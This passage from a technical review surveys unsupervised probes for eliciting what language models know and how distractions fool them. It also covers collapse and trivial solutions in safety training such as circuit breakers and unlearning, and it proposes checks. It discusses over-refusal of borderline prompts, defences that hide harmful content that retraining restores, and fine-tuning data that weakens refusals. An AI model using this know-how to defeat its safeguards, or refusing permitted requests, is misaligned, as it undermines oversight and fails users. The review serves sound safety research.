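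Principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻ is a simpler method that looks for the direction of greatest variance without explicitly accounting for consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this agreement by expanding the expression for the variance. The variance is large when the probe's scores on the two versions are far from zero and have opposite signs, much as the CCS loss requires.

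### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the probes by adding distractions to the prompts. In the first experiment, the language model Chinchilla 70B read film reviews labelled positive or negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when it was added. PCA and another clustering method mostly detected the word instead of the review's label. Many of the 50 CCS probes also detected the word, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

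The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was more resistant, but repeating the opinion several times had a similar effect.

In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question at hand. Earlier examples showed that she answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. PCA was much less affected.

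A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored them. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs as such. In the second experiment, for instance, a probe could have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

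They also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. On TruthfulQA, instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate. If the probes detected only what the model knows, such instructions should make little difference. Results on other models were less consistent.

### Would more consistency help?

One could respond by adding more properties of truth to the loss. This would probably exclude the banana feature, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice's opinion. A person's beliefs are mostly consistent even when they are wrong, and a language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write.

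Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Neither side has counted such features, so the disagreement is hard to settle. The number matters because a few trusted labels might be enough to choose among a handful of candidates but would not be enough for thousands.

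### Alternative losses

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with

L = −(1 − λ)·D + λ·M,

where D is the average of (θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻))² and M is the average of (θ·(φ⁺ + φ⁻))². The weight vector θ has length one. The loss rewards differences between the two versions of a question and penalizes anything they share, with λ setting the balance. At λ = 0 it is the same as PCA on the differences.

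Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random probe | 63.9 |
| CCS | 71.1 |
| PCA on differences | 73.1 |
| New loss, best λ | 75.6 |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7 |

The comparison is biased toward the new loss because Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ. They conclude that CCS succeeds mostly because of contrast pairs, not the exact form of the loss.

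Fry and colleagues also found that CCS outputs can cluster tightly around 0.5 and still be accurate. One probe with outputs near 0.5 was 97.8% accurate, while a more confident probe on other activations was 52.3% accurate. This can happen because the final answer depends only on the sign of θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻), not its size. Like an encoder with a tiny weight, an accurate probe with outputs near 0.5 is numerically close to the trivial solution but has lost no information. They therefore advise against reading the outputs as probabilities.

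### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractions before training the probe. They argue that "Banana" can distract a linear probe because the model also represents combinations of features, such as whether the text contains both "positive" and "Banana". The word itself appears in both versions of the question and should cancel in φ⁺ − φ⁻, but such a combination differs between the two versions, in a direction that depends on the word.

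Suppose the difference φ⁺ − φ⁻ has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the correct label is positive and −1 if it is negative. The second is 3 for prompts with "Banana" and −3 for prompts with "Shed". PCA picks the second coordinate, because its variance is nine times larger. But if we split the data by word and subtract each half's average, the second coordinate becomes zero everywhere, leaving only the coordinate that tracks the correct label.

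In practice the split isn't given, so Laurito and colleagues average φ⁺ and φ⁻ for each question, cluster the averages, and normalise the activations separately within each cluster. The average should encode the word but not whether either version is true, so the clusters should separate "banana" questions from "shed" questions without separating true from false. If the average did encode truth, normalising within clusters could remove the feature the method is meant to find.

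The table gives accuracies on Mistral 7B. The last two rows use a dataset of true and false claims, first with a plain prompt and then with one that attributes the answers to a careful professor.

| Test | CCS (%) | CCS, clustered (%) | PCA (%) | PCA, clustered (%) | With labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
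| Claims, professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation works well against random words and, for CCS, against Alice's stated opinion. It does not reduce sensitivity to the prompt, because there is no distracting feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues say that their method cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Their results also weaken the original criticism somewhat. On Mistral, only a few CCS probes seemed to follow Alice's explicit opinion. On other models, the opinion often did distract the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. The experiment on companies did not replicate on any of the three models tested, and ordinary CCS scored well on it. The theorem still holds, but how often CCS goes wrong in practice appears to vary with the model.

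### VINC

In spring 2023, a team at the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere began work on a successor to CCS. Its name, VINC, stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance, and its terms closely parallel those of VICReg. Like PCA, it looks for a single direction w of length one. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores w·φ of a statement and its negation, averaged over several paraphrases. VINC maximises

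α·[Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻)] − 2γ·Cov(s⁺, s⁻) − β·V,

where V is the average variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same statement. The variance and invariance terms do the same jobs as in VICReg, with paraphrases in place of distorted views. The covariance term does a different one, rewarding a statement and its negation for having opposite scores.

With α = γ = 1 and β = 0, the expression is the variance of s⁺ − s⁻, so PCA on the differences is a special case. PCA is therefore better justified than it first seemed, because maximising that variance already encourages negation consistency. The whole expression has the form wᵀAw for a known matrix A, so the best w is A's top eigenvector, which can be computed without gradient descent. Because w has a fixed length, it cannot shrink to zero or increase the objective by growing.

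A later version, VINC-S, adds a supervised term that pushes apart the average scores of known true and false statements. EleutherAI tested it on the models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), which make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt. EleutherAI trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts, which the models answer truthfully, and then checked whether the probes could find the right answers to harder questions in Bob's prompts.

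The measure was AUROC, the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, with 0.5 as chance. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the difference between the average activations of true and false statements and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly, if at all, and negation consistency made the results worse. Variance mattered most, although EleutherAI had suspected it would be useless because it has no special connection to truth.

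EleutherAI judged the project's experiments "largely unsuccessful", because no method generalised predictably better than the others. The probes were trained on activations at the answer token, a position unlike those the models were fine-tuned on, which is one weakness of the test. EleutherAI thinks paraphrase invariance may be worth trying again on more capable models, whose beliefs might be more consistent.

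VINC is still in use. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package in which VINC is the default probe, and notes that it trains faster than CCS.

Research on unsupervised elicitation has continued with other methods, including an algorithm that Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. It does about as well as training on human labels on benchmarks for common misconceptions, mathematics and judging helpfulness. But good results on these benchmarks do not show how a method behaves when another feature is more prominent than truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties for these methods, and no technique they tried did reliably well on all three.

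## Which safeguards and measurements carry over to language models

The table lists the main safety objectives and the trivial solutions they allow. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in self-supervised learning, whether or not anyone has tried it on the safety objective.

| Objective | Trivial solution | What blocks it | Observed? | Closest self-supervised remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
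| Circuit breakers | Add a long vector and leave the old content in place | Nothing on harmful text | Norm growth yes, surviving content unknown | SIGReg, which fixes the scale |
| RepBend | Lengthen harmful activations without limit | Stopping early | Unknown | A hinge, as in VICReg's variance term |
| RMU | Add the target vector and keep the knowledge in the weights | Nothing on hazardous text | Indirectly, because retraining restores the knowledge | None, since collapse is the goal |
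| RepNoise | Match the noise but still tell inputs apart | Nothing | Unknown | None, since LeJEPA uses the same target to keep information |
| Latent adversarial training | Lengthen activations until the perturbation is negligible | A bound that grows with the activations | Unknown | Scaling outputs to length one |
| Latent adversarial training | Refuse everything | Loss on harmless conversations | Yes, in some models | Negative examples, loosely |
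| Activation consistency | Constant output | Frozen reference | No | A frozen target, as in BYOL's first experiment |
| Activation consistency | Do nothing, because the loss starts at zero | Comparing a shared suffix | Yes, on prefilling attacks | Views that differ where the loss compares them |
| Self-other overlap | Shrink all activations | Stopping early | Unclear | VICReg's variance term |
| Contrast-consistent search | Answer 0.5 to everything | Confidence term | No | VICReg's variance term |
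| Contrast-consistent search | Track any yes-or-no feature | Nothing | Yes | A better choice of views |

The frozen reference carries over best to language models, because a trained language model is a much more informative target than the random network in BYOL's first experiment. None of the objectives in the table has a predictor, which stop-gradient needs to prevent collapse, so that safeguard carries over poorly.

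Penalizing low variance in the activations could help with self-other overlap training. VICReg's variance term uses the same fixed threshold for every coordinate, which makes little sense for a model whose coordinates already differ greatly in scale. Penalizing a coordinate only when its standard deviation falls below its original value would be more sensible. This would stop the activations from shrinking, but it would not preserve the distinction between self and other.

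VICReg's covariance term is less practical because it needs large batches. Circuit-breaker training uses batches of 16 examples, so in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream where every coordinate has variance 1, the term could not fall below about 272.

### Self-supervised remedies on text

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from images. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) tested some of them on text. Its main model, T-JEPA, hides short spans of a sentence and predicts the vectors that a slowly averaged copy of the encoder produces for the hidden tokens. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors, with a stop-gradient on the target, and the model is never trained to predict words.

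With this loss, the best prediction is the average of the target vectors over all plausible completions. Suppose two completions are equally likely and have the target vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best prediction is (0, 0), which gives a loss of 1. If the target encoder represented them as (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) instead, the loss would be 0.01. The stop-gradient prevents the loss from directly training the target encoder to make this change, but the target encoder gradually copies the trained one, so the two can drift together towards representations that no longer separate the completions. This problem affects image patches less because their surroundings leave fewer possibilities.

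On held-out sentences, T-JEPA's effective rank fell from about 4.7 early in training to 1.57, while the average pairwise cosine approached 1. On the training sentences, however, effective rank rose to around 500, so anyone measuring it only there would have missed the collapse. The early value of 4.7 was not in itself a warning sign, since an image encoder trained in a similar way stayed healthy with an effective rank of about 4.8 out of 1,280.

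Dinh and Vo also trained text encoders with several other methods, froze them and fitted classifiers. In the "masked" versions, both views have hidden spans. In the "replaced" version, one view is the original sentence and the other has some words swapped.

| Training | Film reviews, chance 50% | Sentence inference, chance 33% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (predicts hidden words) | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Barlow Twins, masked | 64.3 | 45.6 |
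| VICReg, masked | 63.1 | 43.9 |
| BYOL, replaced | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| BYOL, masked | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| T-JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 |

The explicit spread penalties worked with masking, but BYOL's predictor and averaged target did not. All these methods did much worse than BERT, which assigns a probability to each possible word instead of averaging the words into one vector.

A prediction loss on representations can still be useful alongside a language-modelling loss on words. Dinh and Vo cite results from LLM-JEPA, which learned to turn descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns for text). Accuracy was 57.3% with the language-modelling loss alone, 70.4% with both losses and zero with the representation loss alone. The zero is weak evidence of collapse, because nothing in that run taught the model to write regular expressions. But combining the two kinds of loss seems relevant to self-other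 overlap, whose loss for language models has no term that preserves the outputs.

SIGReg would probably prevent T-JEPA's low rank without making it useful. The total variance of the targets has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a context + variance between the averages of different contexts.

SIGReg constrains only the overall distribution of the representations. Dinh and Vo prove that an encoder can satisfy it almost perfectly even when the context reveals almost nothing about the target, though they have not yet trained T-JEPA with SIGReg to confirm this. A penalty that keeps a safety-trained model's representations spread out has the same limitation, because the variation between prompts may be unrelated to whether they are harmful.

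### Collapse in ordinary fine-tuning

Language researchers were studying collapse during fine-tuning before these safety methods existed. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) used "collapse" to mean the loss of generally useful information when a pretrained model learns a specific task. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained linear classifiers on its representations for six other tasks. These classifiers did worse after standard fine-tuning than after any alternative they tested.

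Their own method, R3F, adds a small random vector z to the input embeddings and penalises any change in the output:

L = task loss + λ·KL(output on x, output on x + z),

where KL is a symmetric version of the usual divergence. A constant output would bring the second term to zero, but the task loss rules that out. R3F preserved more information than standard fine-tuning, including when the model went on to learn three further tasks in sequence. The gains on the tasks themselves were often small. On a test in 15 languages, a variant called R4F raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.4%.

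This kind of collapse is a loss of information, so effective rank may not detect it. Distance from the original activations doesn't measure it either, because, as Aghajanyan and colleagues point out, adding a constant to every representation changes the distances without affecting what the representations can express. This is similar to the trivial solution to circuit breakers, in which the model adds the same large-norm vector to the representations of all harmful text.

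*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) instead ties the fine-tuned representations to their pretrained values, but allows changes that a chosen class of functions can undo. This reduced collapse and improved performance. The paper also cites evidence that resetting the top layers before fine-tuning can help, which suggests that holding them in place may be counterproductive. A safety method could therefore use frozen activations in the lower and middle layers and constrain only the output at the top, though this extrapolates from a different kind of fine-tuning.

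### Shared directions and outlier coordinates

An ordinary language model can look collapsed by the standards used for image encoders, because its activations often share a large component. Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (10, 3) and a harmless one has (10, −3). Their cosine similarity is 0.83, even though their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting the mean of the two activations, (10, 0), changes the cosine similarity to −1.

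*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) measured how closely 169 activations representing demographic groups pointed in the same direction. The length of the average vector was 0.95 times the average length of the vectors, a ratio that would be 1 if they all pointed the same way. In one middle layer, the median cosine between two activations was about 0.90. This was the model's normal state, so a high cosine after safety training is evidence of collapse only if the original model's cosine was lower.

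The usual correction is to subtract the mean. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) do this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* before computing any of their geometric measures. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that a model's output embeddings, the vectors it uses to score possible next words, are spread nearly evenly in all directions once their mean is subtracted.

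Centring doesn't always help. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, it raised the overall correlation between the activations' geometry and survey data from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group tested. Centring can also hide the effect of training. If training adds the same vector to every harmful activation, subtracting the trained model's own mean removes that vector. It is safer to subtract the original model's mean from both models' activations when comparing directions, and to report separately how far each group's mean has moved.

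A few unusually large coordinates can have a similar effect. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum of contributions from each coordinate,

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖·‖v‖).

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between the vectors of almost any two tokens. Suppose each vector has 1,000 coordinates, with the first equal to 100 and the others equal to 1 or −1 at random. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.91, even though 999 of their coordinates are unrelated.

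One correction is to centre each coordinate and divide it by its standard deviation in the original model. The same divisors should apply to the trained model, because dividing by its own standard deviations would hide norm growth. Repeating the measurement without the few largest coordinates also seems worthwhile, to see whether the conclusion depends on them.

### The first token

In many models, the first token has a very large activation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this alone can make the matrix of a text's token activations look almost one-dimensional. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the total squared length of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length.

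If the first activation in a 100-token text has length 100 and the others have length 1, the strongest direction holds at least 99% of the total squared length. The entropy bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive then implies that the effective rank computed from squared singular values is at most about 1.1, even if the other 99 activations all point in different directions. When they removed the source of the large activation in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

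The first token also carries little information about the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that from a particular layer onwards, the first token's activation has nearly the same direction for every input. If all prompts open with the same start marker, the causal mask makes that marker's activation identical across prompts, so including it adds a cosine of 1 to every comparison between them.

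The correction is to leave out the first token and any other token whose activation vector is far longer than the rest, as happens with some punctuation and special markers. Measurements that use only the last token of each prompt avoid most of this problem, but a chat prompt often ends with a special marker, so the length of that marker's activation vector is worth checking too.

### Depth and normalisation

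Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles instead of distances for this reason. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured average lengths of about 9 at the first layer of a Llama model and 942 at the last. An analysis that pools activations from all layers would mostly describe the late ones, because squared lengths are about ten thousand times larger at the last layer than at the first.

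Comparisons should therefore use the same layer in both models and report length and direction separately. It also helps to compute the measures on the stream both before and after normalisation, because the first shows norm growth and the second shows whether that growth affects the next computation.

### Too few prompts

Fifty activations, once centred, cannot have a rank above 49, whatever the size of the model. The bias is large well before the measured rank reaches this limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, analyse the participation ratio, a measure similar to effective rank:

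participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues. When we record every coordinate but use only n prompts, the measured value is roughly

1/measured = 1/n + 1/true.

If the original model has a true dimension of 200 and the trained model has 50, estimates from 50 prompts would be about 40 and 25, so a fourfold loss of dimensions would look like a loss of less than half. With 500 prompts, the estimates would be about 143 and 45.

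Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out every product in which the same prompt appears more than once, because those products cause the bias. Their corrected estimates barely changed with the number of samples, including on activations from a large language model.

The correction for the participation ratio doesn't apply directly to effective rank, but the two measures are related. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. For eigenvalue shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the participation ratio is 2.67 and the effective rank is 2.83. The simplest precaution for effective rank is to use the same prompts in both models and repeat the measurement with more prompts until the result stabilizes.

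### Higher rank with weaker safety

Even an accurate rank measurement doesn't show whether a model is safe. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless-seeming training examples that weaken a model's safety. They scored each example by how much more its activation resembled those of harmful answers than those of refusals, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest- or lowest-scoring examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%, and fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones reduced it to zero.

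Li and colleagues then used the models' representations of harmful prompts to compute the effective rank of a "transformation matrix" for each layer, a quantity taken from earlier work. The effective rank was higher in the less safe models, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They conclude that more varied directions in the representations of harmful prompts compromise safety.

However, the two sets of training examples also differed in other ways. For the related model Llama 3 8B, the highest-scoring answers averaged 354 tokens and the lowest-scoring ones 47. Training on long, varied answers might raise the rank for reasons unrelated to safety. Both models in the comparison were also fine-tuned, so it doesn't show how far either had moved from the original.

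### Higher rank with sturdier refusal

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. When a matrix of refusal activations had a higher stable rank, refusal better survived an attack that removes the average difference between harmful and harmless activations.

Each row of that matrix is a harmful prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. We can write a row as ρ + εᵢ, where ρ is the average shift from harmless to harmful prompts and εᵢ is what is particular to prompt i. Ordinary centring would remove ρ, but here it stays in. If ρ has length 10 and the εᵢ add an average squared length of 100, spread thinly over many directions, the stable rank is about

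(100 + 100)/100 = 2.

When ρ has length 5, the stable rank is (25 + 100)/25, or 5. The stable rank can therefore rise either because refusal has spread over more directions or because the refusal shift has become smaller. Even a model that had stopped refusing altogether might have a high stable rank.

Labunets reduced this ambiguity by comparing cases with similar refusal rates. In one experiment, the model learned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. Labunets took measurements at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the time. When the openings were more varied, the stable rank was higher and refusals dropped less after the attack.

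The proposed mechanism is that refusals with more varied first words produce gradients that push the activations in more varied directions. This variety can be measured by the stable rank of a matrix in which each row marks one refusal's first word with a single 1. The stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if 16 first words are equally common. The stable ranks in the tests on 60 prompts were only about 1 to 3, so the number of prompts did not limit them. The evidence covers one small model, and the attack removed only one direction, so an attacker who removed several might still succeed.

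The two results are compatible because they come from different matrices. One concerns how the model represents harmful prompts in general, and the other the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Neither gives a threshold that would apply to another model.

### Residual-stream structure and false refusals

Liu and colleagues trained small Llama models with different proportions of safety data and found the main directions of variation in each model's residual stream across layers and prompts. They compared each model's direction of third-largest variation with that of the model trained without safety data. As the proportion of safety data rose from 0% to 100%, the cosine between these directions fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 97%.

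This correlation doesn't show that the change in direction caused the refusals, since more safety data could have caused both. The starting rate is also surprisingly high for a model trained without safety data, so the measure may count some answers that are not refusals.

Their remedy is a variance concentration loss on the middle layers. The paper's summary describes it as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the formula is

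L = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the centred activations in order of size. Minimising this loss makes the variance more concentrated. If the squared singular values are 50, 25 and 25 and k = 1, the loss is −0.5. Tripling the strength of the first direction raises 50 to 450 and lowers the loss to −0.9. The formula therefore rewards dimensional collapse, and norm growth along the leading directions is enough to achieve it. Only the ordinary fine-tuning loss works against this.

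Training with the loss raised the model's score on XSTest's borderline prompts from 0.51 to 0.86, while its MMLU score stayed at 0.42. If the code follows the formula, greater concentration accompanied fewer false refusals, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

### A checking procedure

The evidence so far suggests comparing the trained model with the original on held-out harmful, harmless and borderline prompts, ideally several hundred of each. Researchers have used some of the steps below, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a safety objective.

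1. Compute the loss and its gradient before training, separately for each term. If both are near zero, the loss is probably vacuous. If the loss is high but the gradient is zero, as at the start of circuit-breaker training, repeat the check after a few steps. This step is an inference from the formulas.
2. Compute the norm ratio ‖h‖/‖h₀‖ for each group, then multiply it by the cosine between h and h₀ to get the share of the original component that remains. Zou and colleagues plotted norms for circuit breakers on a few prompts. Using the remaining share as a check is an inference.
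3. Compute the centred effective rank of each group in both models. Researchers have measured rank in safety-trained models, but its use for detecting trivial solutions there is an inference.
4. Scale the activations to length one and measure the distances between the group averages. Borderline prompts should usually stay closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. X-Boundary trains for a similar separation, but using it as a check is an inference.
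5. Train new probes on the trained model for information that should survive, such as the topic of a harmless question, and for information that should vanish, such as a hazardous fact. An old probe could fail simply because the activations have moved. Researchers have tested probes on RepNoise and on unlearned models.
6. Test behaviour, including attacks, answers to borderline questions and the coherence of the output. If the aim is to remove knowledge or abilities, retrain the model and test it again. Researchers have tested this step on most of the objectives in the table at the start of this section.

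Probes cannot replace tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a linear probe can still detect harmfulness in models that have become worse at refusing, so a model may represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a run with a circuit-breaker loss lowers the average cosine on harmful text from 1.00 to 0.10, and the retain loss ends near zero. The loss looks good. The remaining checks give these results, with arrows from the original model to the trained one:

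| Check | Harmless | Borderline | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the original | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Norm ratio | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Share of original component left | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centred effective rank | 30 → 30 | 30 → 3.3 | 30 → 30 |
| Distance from the harmless average | – | 0.20 → 1.20 | 0.40 → 1.27 |
| Probe accuracy for the topic (%) | 90 → 90 | 90 → 90 | 90 → 90 |
| Requests answered (%) | 97 → 96 | 88 → 35 | 40 → 6 |

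The problem is visible in the norm ratio. The original activations had length 20, and training added a perpendicular vector of length 199 to all the harmful ones without changing the original component.

Effective rank doesn't detect when the same vector is added to every activation on harmful text, because this leaves the activations' centred covariance unchanged. On borderline prompts, the added vector's length varies, with a standard deviation of 20. This adds a variance of 400 in one direction, compared with 100 from everything else, so that direction holds 80% of the variance and the effective rank falls to 3.3. The drop looks like dimensional collapse even though all of the original variation remains.

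Borderline prompts used to be closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones. Their distance from the harmful average has now fallen from 0.30 to 0.11, and they are 1.20 from the harmless average. The model accordingly answers far fewer borderline questions, which people who ask them are likely to notice. The topic probe works as well as before on harmful text, so the defence has hidden the content from later layers without removing it. A short round of fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests answered from 6% to 38%, almost back to the original 40%.

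If the norm ratio on harmful text were 1.0 and the cosine were still 0.10, only a tenth of the original component would remain, but the rerouting loss would be the same.
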